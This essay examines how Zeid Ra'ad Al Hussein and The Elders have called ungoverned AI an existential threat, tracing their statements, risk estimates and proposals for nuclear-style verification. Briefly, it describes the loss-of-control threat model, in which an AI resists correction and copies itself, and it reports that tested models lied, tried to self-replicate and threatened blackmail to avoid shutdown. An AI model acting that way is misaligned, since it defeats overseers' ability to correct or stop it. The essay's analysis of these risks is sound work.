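# Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein and The Elders on ungoverned AI as an existential threat

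## Who are Zeid and The Elders, and what have they said about AI?

The Elders are an independent group of former heads of state, UN officials and rights advocates. Nelson Mandela launched the group in Johannesburg in July 2007 with the businessman Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel. Since 2023 its members have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) developed without effective public rules threatens all humanity, and have grouped it with nuclear weapons, the climate crisis and pandemics. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, belongs to the group and signed its main statements on AI in 2023 and 2024.

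The Elders have no power to make or enforce rules. They meet heads of government in private, publish statements and work with campaign groups, relying on the reputations that members earned in office. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, has chaired the group since November 2024. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired it from 2018 until then, including when it made its first statements on AI. The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) lists eleven full members. They are also the trustees of the charity behind the group, so a board decision on AI is formally a decision by the members, including Zeid. In the same review, Alistair Fernie, the chief executive, sees truth in two comments he often heard in 2025: that moral authority does not work on leaders who do not respect it, and that the world needs the group's moral voice more than ever.

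Zeid, born in Amman in 1964, represented Jordan at the UN from 2000 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2014, serving as ambassador in Washington in between. Much of his work in those years concerned the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. He chaired the negotiations over what a prosecutor must prove to establish genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. In September 2002 the court's member states elected him the first president of their assembly. Over the next three years, according to The Elders' profile *Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein*, he oversaw the election of the first 18 judges and led the effort to name the first prosecutor. He later led the final stages of the talks that defined the crime of aggression.

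From 2014 to 2018 Zeid was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the official who leads the UN's monitoring of how governments treat people. He criticised governments by name over issues including the war in Syria, the treatment of Rohingya refugees and the US travel ban. He did not seek a second term, saying he was unwilling to "bend the knee in supplication". He joined The Elders in January 2019, and since 2021 he has been president and chief executive of the International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York.

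### "Existential" and "ungoverned"

The Elders use "existential threat" for a danger that puts all humanity at risk, a definition close to the opening line of their *Strategy 2023-2027* (2023). *Strategy 2023-2027* then says that only "some of these threats" jeopardise the existence of human life. Academic writers use the term more narrowly, for a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's future. COVID-19, which The Elders describe as a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions, fits only the broader definition because it put people everywhere at risk but came nowhere near ending the species.

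The group uses "ungoverned AI" to mean AI developed and used without effective public rules, national or international. The phrase implies that the problem is the lack of rules, not the technology itself, which on this view could improve health care and education if it were governed well. It also implies that the remedy is law and diplomacy. AI-risk researchers, who are concerned mainly with catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, also worry about a technical problem. Methods for keeping very capable systems under human control are still imperfect, and a treaty alone does not improve them.

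The members did not settle on the word at once. In 2023 they wrote of "uncontrolled" AI; "ungoverned" came into use in 2024.

### 2023: the strategy and the Seoul statement

In January 2023 Robinson and Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former president of Mongolia, went to Washington to help unveil that year's Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. Elbegdorj (2023) explained a month later, in *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough*, that they did so to mark the launch of a new five-year strategy.

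In that strategy The Elders set up programmes on three existential threats: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. A fourth programme dealt with conflict, which they called a threat in itself and a risk factor for the others. They did not list AI as an existential threat and mentioned it only in the chapter on nuclear weapons, next to hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities, as a technology that gives leaders less time to decide in a crisis and so makes nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely.

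AI joined the list four months later, when the board met in Seoul in May 2023. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, described the change in the group's newsletter, in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*. He recalled the strategy's three existential threats and wrote that since the previous board meeting, in October 2022, "an additional existential threat has gained ever-greater salience". That threat was uncontrolled AI. He wrote that the group would follow developments and look for ways to respond through its existing programmes.

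The Elders' fullest account of their position from that year is the statement they issued at the end of the Seoul meeting. Its central claim is that the very fast progress of AI "poses an existential threat to humanity" unless there is "proper global regulation". Taken literally, the threat is the speed of progress without adequate rules. They also said that AI could bring great benefits in health, education and other areas of the UN's development goals, and that poorer countries must have a share in them.

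The Elders warned that uncontrolled AI could raise the risk of catastrophes such as an accidental nuclear launch or a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, and that terrorists or governments could use it maliciously. They also named threats to democracy, human rights and the equal treatment of citizens. They described AI as making nuclear and pandemic disasters more likely, but did not describe a sequence of events by which AI itself would destroy humanity.

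The Elders pointed to the industry's own statements as evidence that the danger was real. They noted "with alarm" that many chief executives of AI companies admitted to building systems whose application nobody fully understood. They also cited a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which industry leaders had signed that month. The Elders summarised it as identifying AI as "a societal-scale risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war". Their summary keeps the original's comparison but is milder because it omits the word "extinction". The original is a single sentence that calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI".

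The Elders therefore concluded that governments could not leave the industry to regulate itself, and that the permissive approach under which the internet grew up would not be adequate for AI. They wanted a "new global architecture" modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful ends. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. This model probably appealed to The Elders because it combines limits on a dangerous technology with a promise of shared benefits. They added the condition that AI be used in ways consistent with international law and human rights treaties, and observed that no existing agency had the mandate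 and expertise to do all of this work.

In the statement, The Elders also called for a country or group of countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty establishing an international AI safety agency. The commission is a body of legal experts whom the General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law. In the 1990s it prepared the draft statute from which states negotiated the ICC, a precedent that Zeid knew well from its later stages. The Elders did not say what powers the agency should have, whether it would inspect companies, or what would happen to a state that refused to join.

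Eleven Elders, including Zeid, signed the Seoul statement. In a comment published with it, Robinson compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945.

### The 2024 open letter

On 15 February 2024, The Elders (2024) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, especially AI, published an open letter to world leaders. More than 150 public figures and experts from nearly 60 countries had signed by the launch, according to The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in AI, and Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA. Thirteen current and emeritus Elders signed, again including Zeid.

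The letter is about leadership first and about particular threats second. Its authors asked for "long-view leadership", by which they meant political decision-making that looks past election cycles, follows scientific evidence and relies on cooperation between countries. They set out five principles, each of which they presented as a matter of courage:

1. Think beyond short political cycles and deliver solutions for present and future generations.
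2. Accept that lasting answers need compromise and collaboration.
3. Show compassion for all people, with policies that respect everyone's equal dignity and rights.
4. Uphold the international rule of law, with transparency and accountability.
5. Commit to a hopeful vision of a shared future and do not play on past divisions.

A politician could agree to all five without changing any policy, but The Elders and FLI also made one request for each threat. They asked governments to agree how to finance the move to clean energy, relaunch nuclear arms control talks, finish negotiating a fair treaty on pandemics, and begin building global governance that would keep AI from becoming "a runaway risk". The request on AI is the least definite of the four. It doesn't mention the drafting body, treaty or agency that The Elders had named in Seoul.

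They were also more careful about the size of the danger. Much of the letter's opening comes almost word for word from the January 2023 strategy, including the reference to the pandemic that "killed millions and cost trillions" and the remark that some of the threats jeopardise the very existence of life. Right after that remark, the signatories added a sentence conceding that they "do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" of AI will be. Ten of the eleven people who had signed in Seoul also signed this letter.

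The two positions are compatible, because a person can regard something as an existential threat without knowing how probable the worst outcome is. The letter is still the weaker text on AI. It refers to "these existential threats", which is plainly meant to include AI, but nobody reading the letter alone would learn that The Elders had already explicitly called AI an existential threat. The word "ungoverned" appears in the introduction on the co-author's website, not in the letter itself. There, Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* lists "ungoverned AI" as the last of four risks, after the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

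### Two restatements later in 2024

Robinson returned to the stronger wording within months, in a statement that The Elders published under her name about the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The summit was a meeting of governments and companies, unrelated to the group's own board meeting in Seoul a year before. Robinson welcomed the cooperation there between the United States and China, but objected that the summit's commitments were voluntary and wanted binding rules agreed worldwide. "Ungoverned AI poses an existential risk to humanity", she wrote, and it could worsen other problems, from nuclear risks and autonomous weapons to disinformation and the erosion of democracy. She repeated the 2023 call for an international AI safety body and said that her fellow Elders joined her in it. Because the statement carries only her name, it is evidence of the group's position but not of Zeid's own wording.

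Zeid did sign the next collective statement, which The Elders (2024) issued on 21 October with twelve members' signatures. It responded to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy with provisions on AI, which UN member states had adopted in New York that September at the Summit of the Future. The Elders made nearly the same existential claim as in Seoul, with two changes. They replaced "proper global regulation" with "proper global governance, supported by meaningful and enforceable regulation", and they wrote that AI posed an existential threat "as well as more immediate risks", which added present harms to the central sentence.

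Their requests had changed more than their diagnosis. They asked governments to carry out the Compact, particularly its proposals for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They praised the series of AI safety summits and the plan for a network of national AI safety institutes, and they endorsed an expert recommendation that the UN should play "a connecting role" among these efforts. They did not mention the International Law Commission, the treaty, the new agency or the nuclear model. Seventeen months after asking for a new institution with its own treaty, they were asking states to harmonise bodies and initiatives that already existed or had been proposed.

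### AI becomes a programme, 2025 to 2026

The Elders reissued their formal strategy in February 2024, the month of the open letter, but did not add AI to its list of existential threats. *Strategy 2023-2027* (2024) still listed three and mentioned AI only as something that raises the risk of nuclear war. A 2025 reissue kept the same list. The Elders therefore called AI an existential threat in public for more than two years without having a programme of work on it.

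That changed in October 2025, when the board reviewed the strategy at its halfway point and added AI as a fifth programme. The Elders said they chose AI because they had already done some work on it and it fitted the strategy's focus on better leadership and international cooperation against existential threats. Fernie called it the biggest decision of the review. The programme started publicly in July 2026 with *ProHuman*, a podcast The Elders made with FLI and the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Zeid hosts one episode. He was not one of the five Elders who signed the group's call to action earlier that year, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*.

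The Elders' unsigned programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists harms including deadlier warfare, misinformation, mass unemployment, environmental damage, worsening inequality, and "existential threats such as AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons". In 2023 the existential threat was the pace of AI progress without regulation, but this page uses "existential" for particular weapons that AI might help people build or use. Both examples are closely related to nuclear weapons and pandemics, which were already on the group's list of threats before AI was added.

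The Elders now describe the cause more sharply. They argue that a few private actors lead the development of AI, and that neither governments nor international bodies regulate it for the public's benefit. They describe the crisis in AI governance as "a failure of political leadership and international cooperation, not a technical challenge". This is the most explicit form of the idea behind "ungoverned AI", but the claim that the crisis is not a technical challenge goes further than the evidence allows. Governments have been slow, yet some of what their rules would need, such as a reliable test of whether a system is safe, is a technical problem that researchers have not solved.

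The Elders now want governments to work towards "a global norm-setting body", a more modest proposal than an agency like the IAEA, which can send inspectors. They also want governments to bring AI under the rule of law by enforcing existing legislation and adding to it. They want international law to govern military uses of AI, and they support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Santos said at the Vatican in July 2026 (*AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*) that the group was deeply concerned by the lack of any binding global mechanism for governing AI. He warned that as leaders rely more on AI in nuclear decisions, they risk losing meaningful human control over the weapons.

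In their newest text, a set of principles for political leaders dated 21 September 2026, The Elders accuse the world's governments of failing to protect their peoples from "the existential and other threats posed by artificial intelligence", and they call on the United States and China to open negotiations on common safety standards. They write as "former Heads of State and Government", which describes Santos and Robinson but not Zeid, who never held either office. Under the first principle, humanity, they say that AI must not threaten people's "very existence". They also say that "AI must never control humans", which has no counterpart in the Seoul statement or the open letter.

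## Does AI belong on a list with nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics?

The Elders have never set out in one place why AI belongs beside the three older threats. A reader has to piece the case together from the 2024 open letter and the campaign material around it. In its plainest form it runs like this:

1. Nuclear weapons, the climate crisis, pandemics and ungoverned AI could each do grave harm to all humanity.
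2. None of these dangers stops at a border, so no country can deal with them alone.
3. Governments fail to act because politicians think in short cycles and give way to vested interests.
4. Countries have overcome dangers of this kind before by cooperating.
5. All four therefore call for the same kind of leadership, which takes the long view and works across borders.

In a comment that The Elders published, Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, cited the ban on biological weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as precedents.

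The argument for including AI is most persuasive when its conclusion is modest, because it then doesn't require the four dangers to be equally likely, or anyone to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. International institutions take years to build, so governments that wait for proof of a fast-growing and possibly irreversible danger will start too late. AI also affects the other three dangers. For example, a government that negotiates limits on missiles undoes part of that work if its own AI software gives officers less time to judge a warning.

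### Two routes to catastrophe

One way AI could harm all humanity is by making an existing danger worse. A nuclear command that relies on AI to read early-warning data might mistake a false alarm for an attack and have only minutes to discover the error. AI could also help someone make a pathogen. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord explained that very few people want to release a catastrophic bioweapon, but language models enlarge the pool of people who could, making it more likely to include someone who wants to.

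The other route is loss of control, which requires no nuclear weapon or virus. Developers have no reliable way to set or inspect a system's goals, so they might build a system that outperforms people at most tasks but has goals they did not intend. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach its goals if someone switched it off. If it could also copy itself to other computers, people might no longer be able to stop it.

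Nearly everything The Elders have signed about AI concerns the danger that it will make other threats worse. In the Seoul statement, they gave an accidental nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic as examples. In the 2026 call to action, The Elders and their co-signatories warned that "the biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic". They did not mention loss of control, although the signatories included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have both warned about it for years. In October 2024 The Elders repeated that AI posed an existential threat, without saying how.

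This gap weakens the case for listing AI separately. The Elders' strategy treats conflict as a risk factor for the existential threats, not as one of them. If AI mattered only because it made nuclear war and pandemics more likely, it would belong in the same category as conflict. The Elders could answer that AI worsens so many dangers that the combined effect justifies a separate entry. Without that argument, the case depends on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

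They came closest to making that case in a film on ungoverned AI, part of a series on the four threats that The Elders and FLI launched in September 2024. Robinson and Zeid introduced the series. The film runs for just over three minutes and features Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, and Kate Kallot, who founded a company that gathers environmental data in Africa. The Elders' *Long-view Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024) summarises the film's messages for organisations that wanted to share it. One is that developers are on the way to building systems that exceed human abilities, with "no guarantees on what internal goals they might have". The Elders do not attribute the messages to either speaker, but Russell is best known for this argument.

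The film also includes a proposal that legislators set "red lines" and make developers prove that their systems do not cross them, much as drug regulators put the burden of proof on companies. The pack's two examples are that AI systems should not replicate themselves, to guard against loss of control, and should not advise terrorists on building weapons. This proposal is more specific than anything in the Seoul statement.

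Russell discussed red lines with Robinson again in a July 2026 episode of the *ProHuman* podcast. In the episode notes, the producers say that some AI models have lied, tried to replicate themselves and threatened blackmail to avoid being shut off. Much of the evidence for this comes from tests that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. These tests show that current systems can act this way, but they are weaker evidence of how often the systems would do so in ordinary use. The Elders have publicised warnings about loss of control, mostly in other people's words. The main exception among their signed texts is the line in the September 2026 principles that AI must never control humans.

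### Borders, politics and precedent

AI's effects cross borders easily, but only a few countries produce the most advanced systems. In their notes on the podcast's opening episode, on the *New Podcast* page, The Elders place the sources of the largest risks in "a handful of jurisdictions". In this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to the climate crisis, to which nearly every country contributes, or to pandemics, which can begin almost anywhere. An agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the danger today, even if most other countries did not join.

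That may change. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. More countries and companies could then break an agreement, and a pact between two governments would no longer be enough.

The diagnosis of short-term politics fits AI less well than it fits the climate crisis, where politicians impose costs now for benefits that arrive after they have left office. AI could do serious damage much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median AI expert surveyed saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so even a politician who cares only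 about the next ten years has a reason to act.

Rivalry is probably the bigger obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. It reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to retreat from ambitious regulation for fear of falling behind. Even leaders who think decades ahead can decide against limits for this reason. A way to check what rivals are doing would change that calculation. The Elders' point about vested interests is stronger, because a few companies with a lot of money at stake lead AI development.

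The Elders and FLI also wrote in the letter that "the knowledge and resources to address these challenges exist". That is largely true of the climate crisis, since governments know which fuels to replace and with what, but it is false of loss of control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goals of a system more capable than its makers, a problem the film warned about seven months later.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, one of Tegmark's two precedents, set a norm that most countries have respected, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. His other precedent, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, worked far better. It covered particular groups of chemicals with a limited number of producers, and industry could develop substitutes. Advanced AI has no substitute that its developers would accept, and governments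 expect more military and commercial value from it than they did from aerosol propellants.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because governments cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They suggest that a severe AI incident might push even rivals into an agreement. Ord drew a less comforting lesson from COVID-19. Many biosecurity specialists expected the pandemic to bring a burst of spending on defences, followed by neglect, but that spending never came in Britain or the United States.

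### How likely is each catastrophe?

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of the four dangers would cause an existential catastrophe, in the narrower academic sense, within a century. The estimates were about 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

These figures are one philosopher's considered judgement and don't come from a data set. Ord made them before the current generation of AI, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. But even if his figure for AI is three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI still comes out about eleven times as dangerous.

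Ord rated nuclear war low in the table because scientists know of no way in which a war with present arsenals would cause extinction, but it could still kill a vast number of people. In the 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen and that the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the worst emissions path now looks unlikely. For pandemics and AI, Ord found changes in both directions. One of Ord's reasons for optimism about AI was that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. That reason is weaker now that companies sell language models as agents.

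The estimates also fit The Elders' categories poorly. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who posts as MichaelA noted that Ord never defined exactly what his AI estimate covers, but mostly discussed a system that seizes control. The estimate therefore largely covers the route The Elders say least about. Their own examples, an accidental launch and an engineered pathogen, would fall at least partly under Ord's entries for nuclear war and pandemics. Ord also separated engineered pandemics from natural ones, which he put at only about 1 in 10,000, while The Elders' single entry for pandemics covers both.

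The 2026 survey offers a newer comparison, with a different threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but not necessarily extinction or permanent collapse. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Median expert's forecast for 2100 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
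|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | about 30% | about 67% |

"Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert reaches Ord's 1 in 10 only in the rapid case, and for a disaster that could fall well short of Ord's definition. These experts are therefore less pessimistic than Ord, but they still attribute a large share of the total danger to AI.

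Members of the forecasting site Metaculus answered a question closer to Ord's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their average estimate in March 2026 as a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. The AI portion is roughly a third of Ord's figure and falls between the experts' slow and rapid forecasts, but the outcome is far worse than the one the experts considered. Past accuracy does not tell us whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts discussed long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared their answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate.

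The Elders' list can still serve as a call for cooperation, which requires only that countries handle the four dangers better together. But people tend to assume that dangers listed together are equally serious, and on these estimates the four differ by a factor of up to a hundred. Some of the experts who gave AI a high share also argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. If they are right, AI and the other three dangers can't be ranked as separate items.

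Ranking the threats by probability would not settle priorities either. MichaelA pointed out that Ord's figures measure the scale of each problem, not how much good extra work would do. Ord rated nuclear weapons far below AI, for example, but he also reported that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. It had supplied about 45% of that field's funding. An extra million dollars might well achieve more there than in a field with many donors.

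### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The comparison with nuclear weapons matters most in The Elders' proposal for an agency modelled on the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the IAEA keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in a country, backs them up with seals and cameras, and carries out inspections. The agency also works to fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. If someone removes that much from a store, an inspector can find the shortfall.

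A trained AI model consists of weights, long lists of numbers stored in a computer file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI and would have to show inspectors their most valuable secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars consistently advise against copying the IAEA directly, partly for these reasons and partly because the agency has struggled with enforcement.

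The best reply is to monitor the hardware instead of the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a finished model is intangible but points out that making one takes very expensive equipment and energy. Koopmanschap and Barten show how far this approach can go. Only a few firms can make the essential parts of an advanced AI chip. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

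Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, gives the location of just 15%. Satellites can reliably spot a facility that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 top-end chips of the H100 class, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, hidden sites will be the first reason inspections fail. The IAEA has no equivalent problem, because better software does not reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

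The monitoring is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous oversight. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks to learn what the chips are doing between visits, including security features inside chips, devices that monitor chips from outside, interviews with staff and programmes for whistleblowers. States could start the interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon, but the technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

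The reply therefore supports part of the nuclear model. Inspectors could plausibly oversee the training of the largest systems, but not a copy of the weights that is already outside the developer's control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a data centre secure enough to prevent chip theft may still be far less secure than model weights require.

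An inspection agency would also help with some of The Elders' worries more than others. It could check that companies test new models for dangerous biological knowledge, and slow or stop the training of systems that might escape control. It would do little to prevent an accidental nuclear launch, because that danger comes from a military connecting software, perhaps ordinary software, to its warning systems. Arms control talks between the nuclear powers suit that problem better.

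### Public opinion and the UN Secretary-General

In September 2024 The Elders tried to show that the public shared their concern. Twelve members, including Zeid, and eight younger experts and activists wrote The Elders' *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), which they launched in New York just before the UN Summit of the Future. It draws on a poll of people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats*, a summary of the poll, gives the total number of respondents as 10,659, but the country samples it lists add up to 10,452. The poll did not include China or any European country.

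The headline figures run in nearly the opposite order to Ord's estimates:

| Threat | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | The Elders' poll, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 76% call it a significant threat |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 (engineered) | 71% call them a significant threat |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 1,000 | 69% support total disarmament |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 60% call it a significant threat |

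The reversal means less than it seems, because the poll does not rank the threats. Support for disarmament is a view about policy, and people can fear nuclear weapons but still want their own country to keep them. When the pollsters asked about danger more directly, 58% said nuclear weapons were a source of insecurity. According to the summary, respondents also ranked pandemics below nuclear risks, which the headline figures do not show.

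The Elders worded some results more strongly in the call to action than in the summary. The 76% who agreed that climate change is "a significant threat" became 76% who agree that it is "our greatest threat", which is a different claim. For AI, they were instead more specific, describing the 60% as people who see a potential threat to "jobs, security and even truth itself". The more detailed answers fit that description, with 81% worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% afraid of AI-driven cyberattacks, though 29% said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks. None of the published results measures fear of extinction. The finding most useful to The Elders is that 65% supported more international governance of AI, which people can support whichever danger they have in mind.

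In *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, delivered in Davos, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that nuclear weapons were no longer the only existential threat. He named two new ones, the climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of Artificial Intelligence". The wording is so close to The Elders' that their open letter might look like its source. The dates allow this, as UN News' *At Davos, Guterres slams backsliding on climate commitments* (2025) places the speech on 22 January 2025, eleven months after the letter.

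But Guterres had already paired the two dangers four weeks before the letter appeared. In UNRIC's *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (2024), dated 17 January, he spoke of "serious, even existential threats" from runaway climate chaos and from the runaway development of AI "without guard rails". He may have picked up the word "ungoverned" from The Elders, but he did not need them for the comparison. Like The Elders, he did not explain in 2025 how any of the harms he attributed to AI would threaten humanity's existence. He listed deception, disrupted labour markets, lost trust in institutions, effects on the battlefield and deeper inequality.

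## What has Zeid himself said about AI?

Zeid has said little about AI in public, and he made his clearest remarks before he joined The Elders. He signed the group's collective statements of 2023 and 2024, and so accepted in writing that AI without proper rules threatens humanity. But each statement has at least ten other names on it, and the texts don't show who chose the words. His own speeches and interviews are better evidence of what he thinks. In them he often talks about dangers to the whole world, mostly war, lawlessness and pandemics. He does not call AI an existential threat in any of the remarks reported below.

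### The Skoll World Forum, 2024

In April 2024, two months after the open letter, Zeid appeared with Robinson at the Skoll World Forum, an annual meeting in Oxford for people who run and fund social projects. Don Gips, chief executive of the foundation that hosts it, asked him to name the existential threats and explain how long-view leadership could deal with them, which gave him an opening to present The Elders' list.

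In the Skoll Foundation transcript *Finding Power in Connection* (2024), Zeid recalled a First World War memoir whose author wrote of the invincibility of human stupidity. He said the major threat was that people were "releasing ourselves from the protection of the law" and marching towards "terminal stupidity". In his view, leading nations were breaking the rules more and more often, and the officials who should have upheld them were too weak. He compared this to a Premier League match in which the star players foul each other and ignore the referee. The clubs and players have the money and the fans, he said, but the game depends on the referee. He also noted that many wars, including those in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, were near a single line of longitude, 35 degrees east.

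When Robinson complained that Zeid had said "not a word" about long-view leadership, he answered that it takes a deep knowledge of history, law and economics, which too few people at the top have. He said the generation that governed after the Second World War had seen where populism led and kept away from it, but that later politicians made it respectable again, helped by a public that was gullible and afraid of boredom. He thought long-term leadership could "cut across that". He only then turned to The Elders' list, saying that climate change was coming at enormous speed and that governments were trying to agree a pandemic treaty and might fail. He finished by saying that leaders also had to solve today's problems.

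Zeid's answer did not address AI. Robinson added, "He forgot nuclear weapons. And across those three, artificial intelligence." She then described long-view leadership, and he agreed with her summary.

Zeid's omission of AI does not mean much, since he also left out nuclear weapons, even though he had once worked on preventing nuclear terrorism. It is more revealing that, when asked for the major threat, he chose the decline of respect for law. That is not on The Elders' list, and in his view it makes the other dangers harder to handle. This view gives him an obvious reason to worry about a powerful technology without rules, but he did not make that connection in Oxford. Robinson's correction is odd, because she was the most prominent signatory of the open letter, which had presented AI as a fourth threat. She was now counting three, with AI as a factor in all of them.

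Zeid had compared the UN to a referee before, in *Human Rights in a Messy World*, an interview published on 2 April 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argued that governments appoint weak referees and then blame them for the chaos. He expected double standards from the UN's political bodies, but said its independent officials must hold every country to the same rules. He also praised the skill it takes to get 193 countries to agree on a treaty. The interview did not cover AI or autonomous weapons.

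### Technology and human rights, 2017 to 2019

As High Commissioner, Zeid thought about digital technology mainly as a matter of rights. On 14 November 2017 he spoke at Columbia University. Genevieve Zingg, a student who covered the speech for a university blog, quoted him on how satellite images and encrypted messages helped UN investigators in places that governments would not let them enter. He also warned that a company which gives a state data in breach of the right to privacy "risks becoming complicit in human rights abuses". Zingg's article ends with a warning about AI and biometric software, but the description of those technologies is Zingg's, not a quotation from him.

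Another student, Maggie Moran, reported that the speech also covered fully autonomous weapons, which might one day decide to kill without human intervention. Moran described this prospect as particularly disturbing, but she was paraphrasing, so the emphasis may not be exactly Zeid's. None of his other reported remarks from his UN years comes as close to describing a lethal danger from AI. The concern is about machines making decisions over individual lives, and it does not depend on AI threatening the species. According to Moran, Zeid proposed stronger regulation and a grounding in human rights for the people who develop technology.

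He was more explicit a year later, three months after leaving office. Patrick Rosenow, the editor of *Vereinte Nationen*, a German journal on the UN, interviewed him by telephone on 20 November 2018 and asked what the digital age meant for human rights. The journal printed the interview in German as *Wir müssen unsere Stimme erheben* (2018), so his original English wording is lost. Zeid began with privacy, free expression and people's control over their own data. He said these questions would remain central as the world approached a time when AI came to the fore in a way that would bring enormous problems for humanity.

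That is the strongest statement about AI in his own voice from these years, and it takes up part of one sentence. He did not list the problems, but he said how lawyers and governments should respond. He described human rights as a kind of codified customary law that new technology must not displace, and said governments must create a new legal instrument if protecting those rights requires one. He also said that he had visited Silicon Valley twice, and that people there were discussing the need for companies to understand human rights law.

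Zeid's approach therefore starts with existing law and adds to it where it falls short. The Elders' Seoul statement put a new treaty and agency first and made human rights law a condition, which broadly fits his approach. Zeid, Robinson or Hina Jilani could have asked for that condition, since Zeid and Robinson had both been High Commissioner for Human Rights and Jilani, another signatory, is a human rights lawyer.

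One remark in the German interview does not fit easily with the later group statements. Zeid recalled that when he took office in 2014, as the Islamic State group was publishing videos of beheadings, he believed terrorists could do great damage but only states could destroy the planet. The Elders warned in Seoul of malicious use by terrorists, and if AI puts a deadly pathogen within reach of a small group, that distinction no longer holds. Zeid may have changed his mind by 2023, or he may never have meant the remark as a general theory, because he was criticising governments that used terrorism as an excuse to curtail rights.

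In April 2019, shortly after joining The Elders, Zeid published *Here's what will decide whether technology becomes a force for good* in the *Washington Post*. He opened with the familiar argument that people can misuse any useful invention, and with a speech by Tim Cook, then head of Apple, on the need to combine technology with values.

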